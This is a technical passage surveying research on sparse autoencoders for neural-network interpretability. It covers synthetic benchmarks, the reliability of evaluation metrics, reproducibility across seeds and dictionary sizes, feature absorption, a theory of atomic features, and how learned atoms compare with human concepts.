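The 3,200 atoms occurred independently of one another, but real concepts don't. A text about golden retrievers is also about dogs, and dogs often appear with leashes. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger test that includes such relations. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Of all the features, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have at most one active child at a time. Weaker random correlations also link features.

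The recommended SAE has only 4,096 atoms, because the dictionaries people train for language models probably have fewer atoms than the models have features. It therefore can't recover every feature, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the quality of the atoms it does learn. One score pairs each atom with a different true feature and averages the pairs' cosine similarities. The other is an F1 score for how well each atom's activity predicts the presence of its best-matching feature.

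None of the five SAE designs tested came close to perfect. Matryoshka had the best atoms by both measures despite poor reconstruction, and its F1 score peaked at about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the representations contained information that the SAEs did not extract. Stronger correlations between features generally raised explained variance but slightly lowered F1, as expected if SAEs merge features that often occur together, as in the beach atom example.

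*Matching Pursuit* had the opposite result, reconstructing the representations best but recovering the known atoms poorly. It chooses atoms one at a time, picking the atom most closely aligned with the representation, subtracting that atom's contribution, and repeating on what is left.

This can go wrong with the earlier atoms for water, (1, 0), sand, (0, 1), and snow, (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with water and sand at strength 1 is the point (1, 1). The readings are 1 for water, 1 for sand and 1.4 for snow, so the method picks snow. Subtracting 1.4 times the snow atom leaves (0.16, −0.12). The method then picks water, at strength 0.16, which leaves (0, −0.12). These two atoms account for more than 99% of the point's squared length, but snow, the stronger one, is not in the photograph, and the method has not picked sand.

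Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether overlap causes this problem by packing the same features into fewer dimensions. The other designs then explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even though both measures of its atoms' quality fell. It was using accidental overlaps between features to rebuild the data more accurately. Judging the designs by reconstruction alone would therefore have favored Matching Pursuit, and would have been most misleading where the overlap was greatest.

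The two synthetic tests gave conflicting results for Matryoshka. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. With 20 atoms active, the average similarity between its true and learned features was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK. The two groups used different recovery measures and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK. The ranking of designs therefore depends on how each group trains and scores them, even on the same synthetic data.

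### Which scores detect a bad dictionary?

SynthSAEBench can also be used to test the scores themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. The audit compared a perfect dictionary, made of 4,096 true features with exactly the right strengths, against 35 SAEs trained on the synthetic data. A valid measure should rank the perfect dictionary first and the SAEs roughly by how well they recover the features.

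Probing did fairly well, since its score generally rose with recovery, but the score stopped distinguishing SAEs long before their recovery was perfect. When the classifier could use 16 atoms, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between their atoms and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Two other measures failed. *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data where all the doctors are men. It switches off the atoms most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. With ten atoms switched off, the standard setting, SCR scored the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 switched off, better dictionaries tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64).

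*Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) switches off the atoms that matter most to a classifier for one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for other classes still work. At its standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with recovery (−0.03). With 500 atoms switched off, both measures also fell during training on Gemma, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

SAEBench's description and editing scores need real text or a real model, so Chanin could not check them against known features. The audit instead used two damaged versions of a trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One had a shuffled decoder, so each atom kept its pattern of activity but received another atom's direction. The other had random weights and a threshold that kept the usual number of atoms active.

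| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, standard version | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, larger version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Description | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Probing and description cannot detect the shuffled decoder because they use only the atoms' activity, not their directions. This also helps explain why the frozen decoder did so well at probing, since its encoder was still trained. All six measures detect the random weights, but their probing score of 0.74 could easily be mistaken for that of a weak but meaningful SAE.

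TPP and SCR detect both kinds of damage but are unreliable for comparing SAEs that work. Editing also detects both, but it scored the soft-frozen decoder as highly as the trained SAE. Chanin damaged a finished SAE, while Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs to work within the constraint, and it is easier to detect a broken dictionary than to tell the right atoms from a useful substitute.

Small differences between SAEs are even harder to measure. Chanin trained four versions of Matryoshka that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the versions, and four of those seven were basic checks such as reconstruction error. On nine scores, a different version did best for each seed. The audit recommends dropping SCR and TPP and finds the larger version of probing, with 113 datasets, the most reliable of the six. Reconstruction error is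 steadier than any of them, but the Matching Pursuit results show that it can improve while the atoms get worse.

### A lower bar than a real model

Synthetic data suit SAEs unusually well because each representation is a sum of a few fixed directions, which is the assumption behind SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat SynthSAEBench as a minimum requirement, since a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. They also argue that networks storing concepts in some other form can't fully explain current failures, because SAEs perform poorly even when the assumption is true.

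Passing the test would establish much less, because some concepts in a real network may not be single directions, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to simulate. TopK recovered equally common atoms almost perfectly but performed only ordinarily on Gemma, so a success of this kind is not a reliable guide to how a method will do on a real network.

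Synthetic tests can also be too hard in some respects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that a feature's overlap with its closest neighbour grows roughly as √(ln N ÷ D) for N features in D dimensions, so the number of dimensions matters far more than the number of features. By this formula, the overlap in the test with 3,200 atoms is about two and a half times that in SynthSAEBench. They estimate that SynthSAEBench itself has as much overlap as a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The 7% to 9% recovery is therefore evidence of a weakness in these designs, but not an estimate of how many of a real model's features they find.

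### Replies in defence of SAEs

SAEs might represent a concept through a group of atoms even if no single atom does. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by allowing the probing classifier five atoms instead of one. Trained SAEs then beat the best baseline by about 3 to 7 percentage points, so training helps, but only modestly. They also point out that researchers usually name and edit atoms one at a time, which makes sense only if individual atoms mean something.

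A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers consider the result from random language models valid but partly due to the particular system used to write and score descriptions. The commenter also finds it unsurprising that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. If so, the atoms may still be useful for studying text, but they are weaker evidence about how a model works.

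There is also some direct evidence that SAEs are useful. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that partly suppressing SAE atoms gave more precise control over concepts than partly suppressing the model's own neurons. This favours atoms over neurons for this task, but it does not address the random baselines. Results on other tasks are less favourable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used practical tasks because there is no list of true concepts to test against, and found that SAEs did not consistently beat simple methods at detecting concepts when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

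Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts. They argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown ones, and that this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones. An atom can suggest a hypothesis that researchers then check by other means, so the dictionary doesn't have to be correct to be useful for discovery. But the interesting features must appear in it, and in the synthetic tests rare features were the most likely to be missing.

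## Are the same atoms found every time?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights, and the researcher chooses how many atoms it has and which text it learns from. These factors do not change the network under study, so an atom that appears only under some of them reflects the method at least partly. In the synthetic tests, most designs found only the most common atoms, which suggests that atoms could often vary in this way. Researchers can check this on a real network by training the SAE again and comparing the results.

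### Changing only the random seed

Atoms have no fixed order, so atom 17 in one dictionary may correspond to atom 5,203 in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) therefore used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each atom with a different atom in the other dictionary so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They matched the encoder weights and the decoder directions separately, and counted an atom as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, but unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close.

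Two SAEs with 32,768 atoms were trained from different random seeds on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They shared only 42% of their atoms. SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the atoms in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

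Some of the unmatched atoms had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for detection. Its partner in the second dictionary responded to fragments of longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses readable atoms that another seed would have found.

The overlap fell when the dictionary had more atoms or more of them were active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). They recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

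### Which atoms fail to reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 atoms each on a layer of GPT-2. For each atom in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a match, comparing only decoder directions. The average was about 0.75, so two runs typically share about three quarters of their atoms. The Pythia experiment, which found 42%, used a different model, part of the network, dictionary size and matching rule, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for SAEs in general.

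About half of the atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call these two groups stable and unstable, although other researchers use "stability" for how easily atoms can be told apart. The size of each group depends on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Atoms active | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
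| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In this comparison, the designs that rebuild representations best are also the least reproducible.

Unstable atoms contribute less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Switching off a set of stable atoms damaged both much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable atoms are active less often. Unstable atoms also tend to have shallower meanings. Their descriptions contain the word "substring" more often than those of stable atoms (38.9% versus 11.3%) and "phrase" less often (4.1% versus 32.0%).

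One possible cause is that some features share only a few dimensions. In a synthetic test with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 features had unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but an atom for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Many sets of directions in a plane can reconstruct the same points about equally well, so SAEs trained with different seeds learn different sets. In GPT-2, the space covered by one run's unstable atoms also fit the unstable atoms of other runs well. But this space is much larger than a plane. It effectively takes up 59% to 65% of GPT-2's dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable atoms.

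Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable group was far smaller than in the trained model, so measuring reproducibility can reveal the failure that description scores did not detect in the earlier tests on random models. The team also made dictionaries more reproducible by pooling atoms from several runs, keeping the ones that reappeared most, and briefly training the result. Most atoms in the final dictionary were stable, and it rebuilt representations almost as well as an ordinary one.

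### Larger dictionaries use different units

No dictionary size is obviously correct. Early work at Anthropic found one atom for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, that atom became three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. If splitting were the only change, a larger dictionary would be a more detailed version of a smaller one.

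Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this on GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 atoms. They added atoms from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, which they call stitching. Some added atoms improved the reconstruction, which means they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already represented their information, and the sum then counted it twice. Small dictionaries therefore omit some features and describe others too coarsely.

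Some atoms in the larger dictionaries resembled several atoms in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those atoms. In an example by Leask and colleagues, the inputs are shapes in three colours and three forms. A six-atom dictionary describes a blue square using two atoms, "blue" and "square". A nine-atom dictionary can have one atom for each coloured shape, so only one needs to be active. The SAE's training favours the nine-atom dictionary, as it can favour a merged atom for a beach, although the nine atoms contain no new information.

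Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in real dictionaries by training a second SAE on the atoms of the first. It split an atom for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Parts like these resembled atoms from smaller dictionaries, so enlarging a dictionary can make its atoms less basic. The researchers conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task.

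### Why "short" may not count as starting with S

A general atom can also remain in a larger dictionary but stop responding to some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this *feature absorption*. Let the direction for "starts with S" be (1, 0) and the direction for everything specific to the word "short" be (0, 1). The representation of "short" is then (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions as atoms uses both to rebuild it, with a total strength of 2.

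If the second atom is replaced with (0.71, 0.71), it rebuilds "short" by itself, at strength 1.41. Other words that start with S still use the first atom. The reconstruction is just as good and sparser, but the first atom has to be inactive on "short". It therefore means "starts with S AND NOT 'short'", even though its label is still "starts with S".

Unlike the beach atom, this solution makes no other input harder to describe, because "short" never occurs without its S. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the SAE's loss when one feature occurs only together with another. In a simulation, the SAE perfectly recovered four features that occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them could occur only alongside another.

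They found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B while the model was naming the first letters of words. Atom 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". Atom 1085, which responds to forms of that word, was active instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as atom 6510's is, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off atom 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other atom. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching off atom 1085 had no significant effect.

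Ordinary splitting is easier to deal with. Another SAE had one atom for words starting with a lowercase "l" and one for an uppercase "L", and joining the two with OR recovers the general concept. With absorption, the exceptions are arbitrary words, and someone has to find each of them. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. They found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. This is a serious problem for anyone using an atom to detect, for instance, deceptive behaviour, because the atom can look right in every passage where it is active and still miss cases.

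### Whether more data helps

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. The smaller amounts were often enough for nearly the same quality of reconstruction. Far fewer of the atoms were the same, by the matching rule that Paulo and Belrose used. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

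| Training tokens | ReLU: shared atoms | BatchTopK: shared atoms | BatchTopK: same partner for encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% | 66.6% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% | 80.2% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% | 83.5% |

The last column omits the 0.7 similarity requirement. Partners matched without it can have quite different meanings. For example, one atom described as medical, particularly about cancer, had a partner for mathematical expressions and code.

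The agreement may be inflated. In two of the paper's three example pairs, both members have the same position number in their respective dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so the comparison probably doesn't measure the effect of changing the seed.

More data helped, but Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem that shows why it may not be enough. Two SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same atoms if they share the same objective, the samples represent the same distribution, training finds the best solution, and all the best solutions contain the same atoms. More data brings the samples closer to the full distribution, but it cannot make the best solution unique if several dictionaries are equally good. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable atoms fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%,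 even with 10 billion tokens.

### A theory in which true atoms exist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this evidence is compatible with a single correct set of atoms. They start from a postulate about the representation f(x) of a text x:

f(x) = Az(x)

This is the sum that SAEs approximate, with M atoms as the columns of A. The list z(x) holds their strengths, of which at most K are positive for any text and the rest are zero. The atoms must also be well separated: for some constant γ above zero, every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries must satisfy

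‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

In words, no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out. Each representation therefore has only one description with K or fewer atoms. If it had two, their difference would be a combination of at most 2K atoms that cancels out exactly.

The uniqueness theorem has one more condition, that the texts are rich. Every set of K atoms must occur together, with strengths that vary freely. Suppose a rival dictionary, also well separated, describes every representation exactly. The theorem then rules out three possibilities:

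- The rival cannot manage with fewer than K atoms per text, whatever its size.
- If it has M atoms and uses at most K per text, it must be the same dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than M atoms, it must use at least 2K of them for some text.

For example, if a million atoms can describe every text with at most 50 atoms per text, a dictionary with one atom fewer needs at least 100 atoms for some text. Making a sparse dictionary slightly smaller therefore makes some descriptions twice as long.

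The nine coloured shapes can reduce the atoms per input from two to one only because the example is not rich, so they do not contradict the theorem. If an input could have "blue" at strength 1 and "square" at strength 0.3, a single "blue square" atom with fixed proportions could not rebuild it.

### Why a small dictionary might still find true atoms

Real SAEs have fewer atoms than the theory assumes the model has, and they reconstruct representations only approximately. The *recovery principle* covers this case. Peng and colleagues illustrate it with a person who has a limited vocabulary and a window overlooking a tree beside a sidewalk. The single word "sidewalktree" would describe this view and save space in the vocabulary. But to describe a tree without a sidewalk, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary would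 then be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and the descriptions would be longer. The ordinary words are therefore better as long as trees and sidewalks sometimes occur apart.

The formal version is that a dictionary with m atoms recovers every true atom i for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

pᵢ is the share of texts in which atom i is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares over all but the m most common atoms, and C is a constant independent of the dictionary's size. The guarantee requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, that the strengths vary, that the SAE allows the right number of active atoms, and that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms.

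The guarantee is weak in practice. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed grows only with the square root of m. When m is 4,096, that number is 64 multiplied by an unknown constant. SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations by Peng and colleagues, but the theorem doesn't predict how much real dictionaries should overlap.

A second version of the theorem covers nested features, such as "cat" and "dog" within "pet". An SAE with one atom does best with a blend that is active for both animals. With two atoms, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no atom is active for all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. The general feature should therefore disappear in medium-sized SAEs and return in larger ones.

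### Tests on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. The SAEs were trained on about 90 million embedded texts, with 32 to 128 atoms active at a time.

The first prediction is that many atoms in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one. With 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Results for other sizes were lower, as these figures for Gemini show:

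| Atoms in dictionary | Matched with another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

The smallest dictionary changes very little from seed to seed, but two fifths of its atoms have no match in at least one larger dictionary. Agreement between seeds is therefore not enough to show that an atom is basic. The largest of the three dictionaries was compared with only two larger ones, yet fewer than half of its atoms had a match in both.

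The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Across five collections of texts, pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 atoms each shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. However, only two of the ten pairs of collections had no source datasets in common, and one of those two compared datasets built from Wikipedia with the rest.

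The third prediction is that sufficiently large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. Peng and colleagues checked this with the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. Recovery was best on average at 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. The largest Gemini dictionary also contained chains such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". For words beginning with "a", the general feature disappeared and returned as predicted. The table gives the share of words in each group that activated the best atom for "starts with a":

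| Atoms in dictionary | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 atoms, separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the missing words, much as the atom for "short" took over from "starts with S". But the largest dictionary also allowed 128 active atoms, while the smaller two allowed 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every size, the dip disappeared, so the general feature may have returned because of the looser limit rather than the larger dictionary.

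### Different explanations of the same results

Both sides can accept most of the measurements, but they interpret them differently. As the Gemini dictionaries grow, the share of atoms matched across seeds falls from 91.8% to 54.5%, but the number matched rises from 470 to 17,856. Paulo and Belrose interpret a falling share as a sign that SAEs diverge with scale. On the atomic theory, larger dictionaries keep adding true atoms, along with many rare ones that they cannot yet recover reliably.

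| Observation | Sceptical explanation | Atomic theory |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds give different atoms | Many decompositions work about equally well | Dictionaries agree on common atoms and differ on rare ones |
| General features split | The right units depend on the chosen size | The dictionary is too small, or too few atoms may be active |
| Specific atoms absorb general ones | Rewarding sparsity causes this whenever features are nested | The limit on active atoms is too strict |
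| Large dictionaries contain combinations | A larger dictionary is not more basic | The combinations separate with enough atoms and a suitable limit |

The disagreement about absorption depends partly on whether feature strengths vary. In the simulation by Chanin and colleagues, every feature had the same strength whenever it was present, so one atom could replace two without error. The theorem for nested features assumes that the strengths of the general and specific features vary separately, so one atom with fixed proportions is not enough. A concept such as "starts with S" is either true or false of a word, so its strength may vary little.

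The tests also used different kinds of representation. The sceptical studies examined layers inside language models, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural next place to test their predictions. In the simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues, some features share a plane. These features would break the theory's separation rule, because any three arrows in a plane can be combined to cancel out. If a language model stores some features this way, neither a larger dictionary nor more data would determine a unique set of atoms for them.

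## Do the atoms match human concepts?

Even if two training runs found exactly the same atoms, those atoms could still divide up the inputs differently from the way people do. Researchers can check this by comparing the set of inputs that activate a unit (a neuron or a dictionary atom) with the set of inputs that fall under a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats finding a unit for a concept and finding a concept for a unit as two ways of lining up these sets.

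### Three grades of match

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three grades of match. A unit *detects* a concept if it is active on every input that fits the concept. This is a weak condition, since a unit that is active on every input detects every concept. A unit *separates* a concept if it is also inactive on all other inputs in the data.

*Approximation* compares the unit and the concept across the whole representation space, including regions that contain no data. Suppose photographs with water all score between 1 and 2 along some direction, and all other photographs score below 0. A unit that is active above 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly, but it would also classify an unusual new photograph that scored 50 as water. The approximation error is the share of the space where the unit and the concept disagree, with regions weighted as the researcher chooses.

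A group of units can also match a concept. Zhang and colleagues count a group as active when all its members are active, which amounts to joining them with AND.

### What a single unit can separate

A ReLU unit is active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. If the representations are points on a sheet of paper, the unit is active everywhere on one side of a straight line. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU unit can separate a concept from all other inputs exactly when the concept's hull neither overlaps the hull of those other inputs nor touches its edge.

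Suppose we plot photographs of lakes at (0, 0) and four other kinds of scene at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The lakes are inside the diamond formed by the other four, so any line we draw leaves at least one other kind of scene on the same side as the lakes. This means no single unit can separate the lakes from all the other scenes.

Two units can identify lakes together. One is active where x + y is below 0.5, and the other where x + y is above −0.5. Each also responds to two other kinds of scene, so each looks polysemantic, but only lakes activate both.

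A group of units joined by AND can match a concept if the concept's convex hull contains no other inputs and none lie arbitrarily close to it. Some concepts fail even this test. Suppose photographs of bridges lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and photographs of lakes lie halfway between them. Any group of ReLU units that is active on both sets of bridges is also active on the lakes. Joining two units with OR, one for each side, can separate the bridges from the lakes, but adding more units with AND cannot.

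These theorems give conditions under which suitable units can exist, but they don't show whether training will find them. In a simulation with a surrounded concept, the best single atom of a ReLU sparse autoencoder (SAE) had an F1 score of 0.405, and seven atoms together reached 0.887. With a TopK SAE, the score rose from 0.441 for one atom to 0.958 for three.

A TopK atom is active only if it is also among the K strongest, so the atoms it competes with help determine its boundary. The region where it is active can consist of several separate pieces. Zhang and colleagues also tested ten classes of photographs and five levels of star rating for reviews. For 12 of these 15 concepts, the best match overall was a single TopK atom. A close match between a concept and one TopK atom can therefore depend on many other atoms.

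A combination of atoms can also partly match a concept that was missing from the SAE's training data. One TopK atom matched the class tench, a kind of fish, with an F1 of 0.98 when the training data included photographs of tench. When Zhang and colleagues left those photographs out, the best combination of atoms learned from other classes reached 0.80.

### The concept lattice

One atom can belong to several concepts and one concept to several atoms. Zhang and colleagues organise these relations with *formal concept analysis*, a branch of mathematics that works from a table of objects and their attributes. Here is a small example with four photographs and three units:

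| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | active | active | active |
| Lake | active | – | active |
| Desert | – | active | active |
| Indoor pool | active | – | – |

To place a concept, we list the units that are active on all of its photographs, then collect every photograph that activates all those units. "Sand" covers the beach and the desert. Units 2 and 3 are active on both photographs and on no others together, so we collect the same two photographs. "Lake" covers only the lake. Units 1 and 3 are active on it, but they are also active on the beach, so we collect both the beach and the lake. Separating the lake from the beach would require NOT, which this method does not use.

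Sets that come back unchanged are *closed*, and together they form the *concept lattice*, ordered from the largest sets to the smallest. This table has six:

- all four photographs
- beach, lake and pool
- beach, lake and desert
- beach and lake
- beach and desert
- beach alone

The set "beach and lake" is the region that units 1 and 3 share, and no single unit picks it out. A person might call this set "natural water". In a real network, a lattice can contain many sets that people have no word for and omit many that people can name.

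### First letters in Gemma

Zhang and colleagues applied this analysis to 36 SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B, using 168,964 tokens and their first letters. Real atoms rarely cover a concept completely, so the researchers relaxed the definition and counted an atom as covering a letter if it was active on at least 70% of the tokens that start with that letter. They then matched each letter to the covering atom that was active on the fewest tokens.

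A match counted as good if at least 70% of the tokens that activated the atom also started with the letter. Only 5% of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter passed. In 55%, the atom covered no other letter but was typically active on 2.7 times as many tokens as start with the letter. Picking the atom with the best F1 score instead also gave 5%. The model's representations do contain the first letter, since a linear classifier could read it from them with 95.8% accuracy.

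The extra tokens for the "b" atom include "getBean" and "listBox", and the atoms in general favour tokens with the letter in second place. Their meaning seems closer to "the letter near the start", but simple descriptions of this kind reached an F1 of only 0.55 to 0.65 on the whole vocabulary. A rule that a language model wrote for the "b" atom scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group, so it did not penalise rules that were too broad.

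In feature absorption, a specific atom, such as one for "short", seems to take over cases from a more general one, such as "starts with S". The lattice also suggests that what looks like a list of exceptions to a human concept can be an overlap between two of the SAE's own concepts. In one SAE, the atom for "s" missed 682 tokens, and a single other atom absorbed 306 of them. That atom responds to "st" anywhere in a token, as in "estanding", and only 56% of its tokens start with "s", so it is not a special case of the "s" atom. Across all the SAEs, none of the 7,067 absorbing atoms was a special case of the atom it took cases from. Under either account, someone who relies on the "s" atom will miss the same tokens.

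The atoms mostly did not preserve the hierarchies among human concepts. For example, tokens that start with "st" are a subset of those that start with "s", but only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs of this kind had nested atoms. In many cases, both concepts had the same atom. In others, the narrower concept fell under an unexpected atom, such as "tw" under the atom for "w" instead of "t".

Going from atoms to human concepts worked better in some cases. When the outer atom of a nested pair was active on less than 1% of tokens, the inner atom's concept was a kind of the outer atom's concept in 70% of the 40 pairs tested. For example, atoms for Reuters and CNN lay inside one for news media. However, 87% of nested atoms lay inside an atom active on more than 10% of tokens, and the same was true of only 3% of the pairs tested in that group.

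### Can people name the shared regions?

Zhang and colleagues also examined regions shared by two atoms, using 120 pairs that were active together at least five times as often as chance would predict. They gave a language model 30 tokens from inside each shared region and 30 from outside, and the model wrote a rule of at most 20 words. The rule had an F1 above 0.7 for 37 of the 120 regions, or 31%.

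Some of these regions were combinations that a person would expect. An atom for ancient peoples and places shares words such as "ancient" and "fossil" with an atom for words meaning "outdated". In seven cases, a language model identified nothing in common between the two atoms, but their shared region was a clear concept. For example, one atom responds to forms of "add" and another to verbs of arranging and sorting. Together they pick out verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete", with an F1 of 0.94.

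For six of the 120 regions, the language model found no pattern, even though one of those pairs was active together 18 times as often as chance. Another 77 had a rule that fitted poorly. These counts depend on the model that writes the rules and on their 20-word limit, so a region without a good rule may still have a meaning. But the test used balanced samples, which make it easier for broad rules to pass, so 31% may overstate the share of regions with a good rule.

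### Atoms that can be told apart

Hu and colleagues first defined what makes a direction a basic unit, or atom, of a representation, and then compared these atoms with human concepts. The atoms must rebuild the representations accurately, and no representation may have two different descriptions that use K atoms or fewer.

The limit on overlap in their definition, 1/(2K − 1), guarantees the second property. As in the uniqueness argument of Peng and colleagues, a second description would require a combination of up to 2K atoms to cancel out. But if every atom has length 1 and no two overlap by more than μ, the squared length of any such combination is at least

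(1 − (2K − 1)μ) × (sum of the squared strengths)

When μ is below 1/(2K − 1), the first factor is positive, so the atoms cannot cancel out.

Hu and colleagues rescale the space using the overall spread of the representations before they measure overlap by angle. They do this because one could stretch a representation in some direction and have the next layer undo the stretch, which would change the angles between atoms without changing the network's output. Before rescaling, the representations of unrelated things, such as randomly chosen Wikidata entries, tend to point in similar directions, but after rescaling most are close to 90 degrees apart.

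Stability is the paper's measure of how distinguishable the atoms are. A score of 95% means that 95% of atom pairs stay below the limit when K is large enough for 95% of the inputs. Stability does not measure whether another training run would find the same atoms. The table gives average results for six layers of Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Distinguishability |
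|---|---|---|
| Published SAE with 16,000 atoms | 72% | 68% |
| ReLU | 75% | 86% |
| TopK, 50 active atoms | 89% | 39% |
| TopK, 20 active atoms | 80% | 85% |
| JumpReLU | 95% | 98% |
| BiJumpReLU | 97% | 99.8% |

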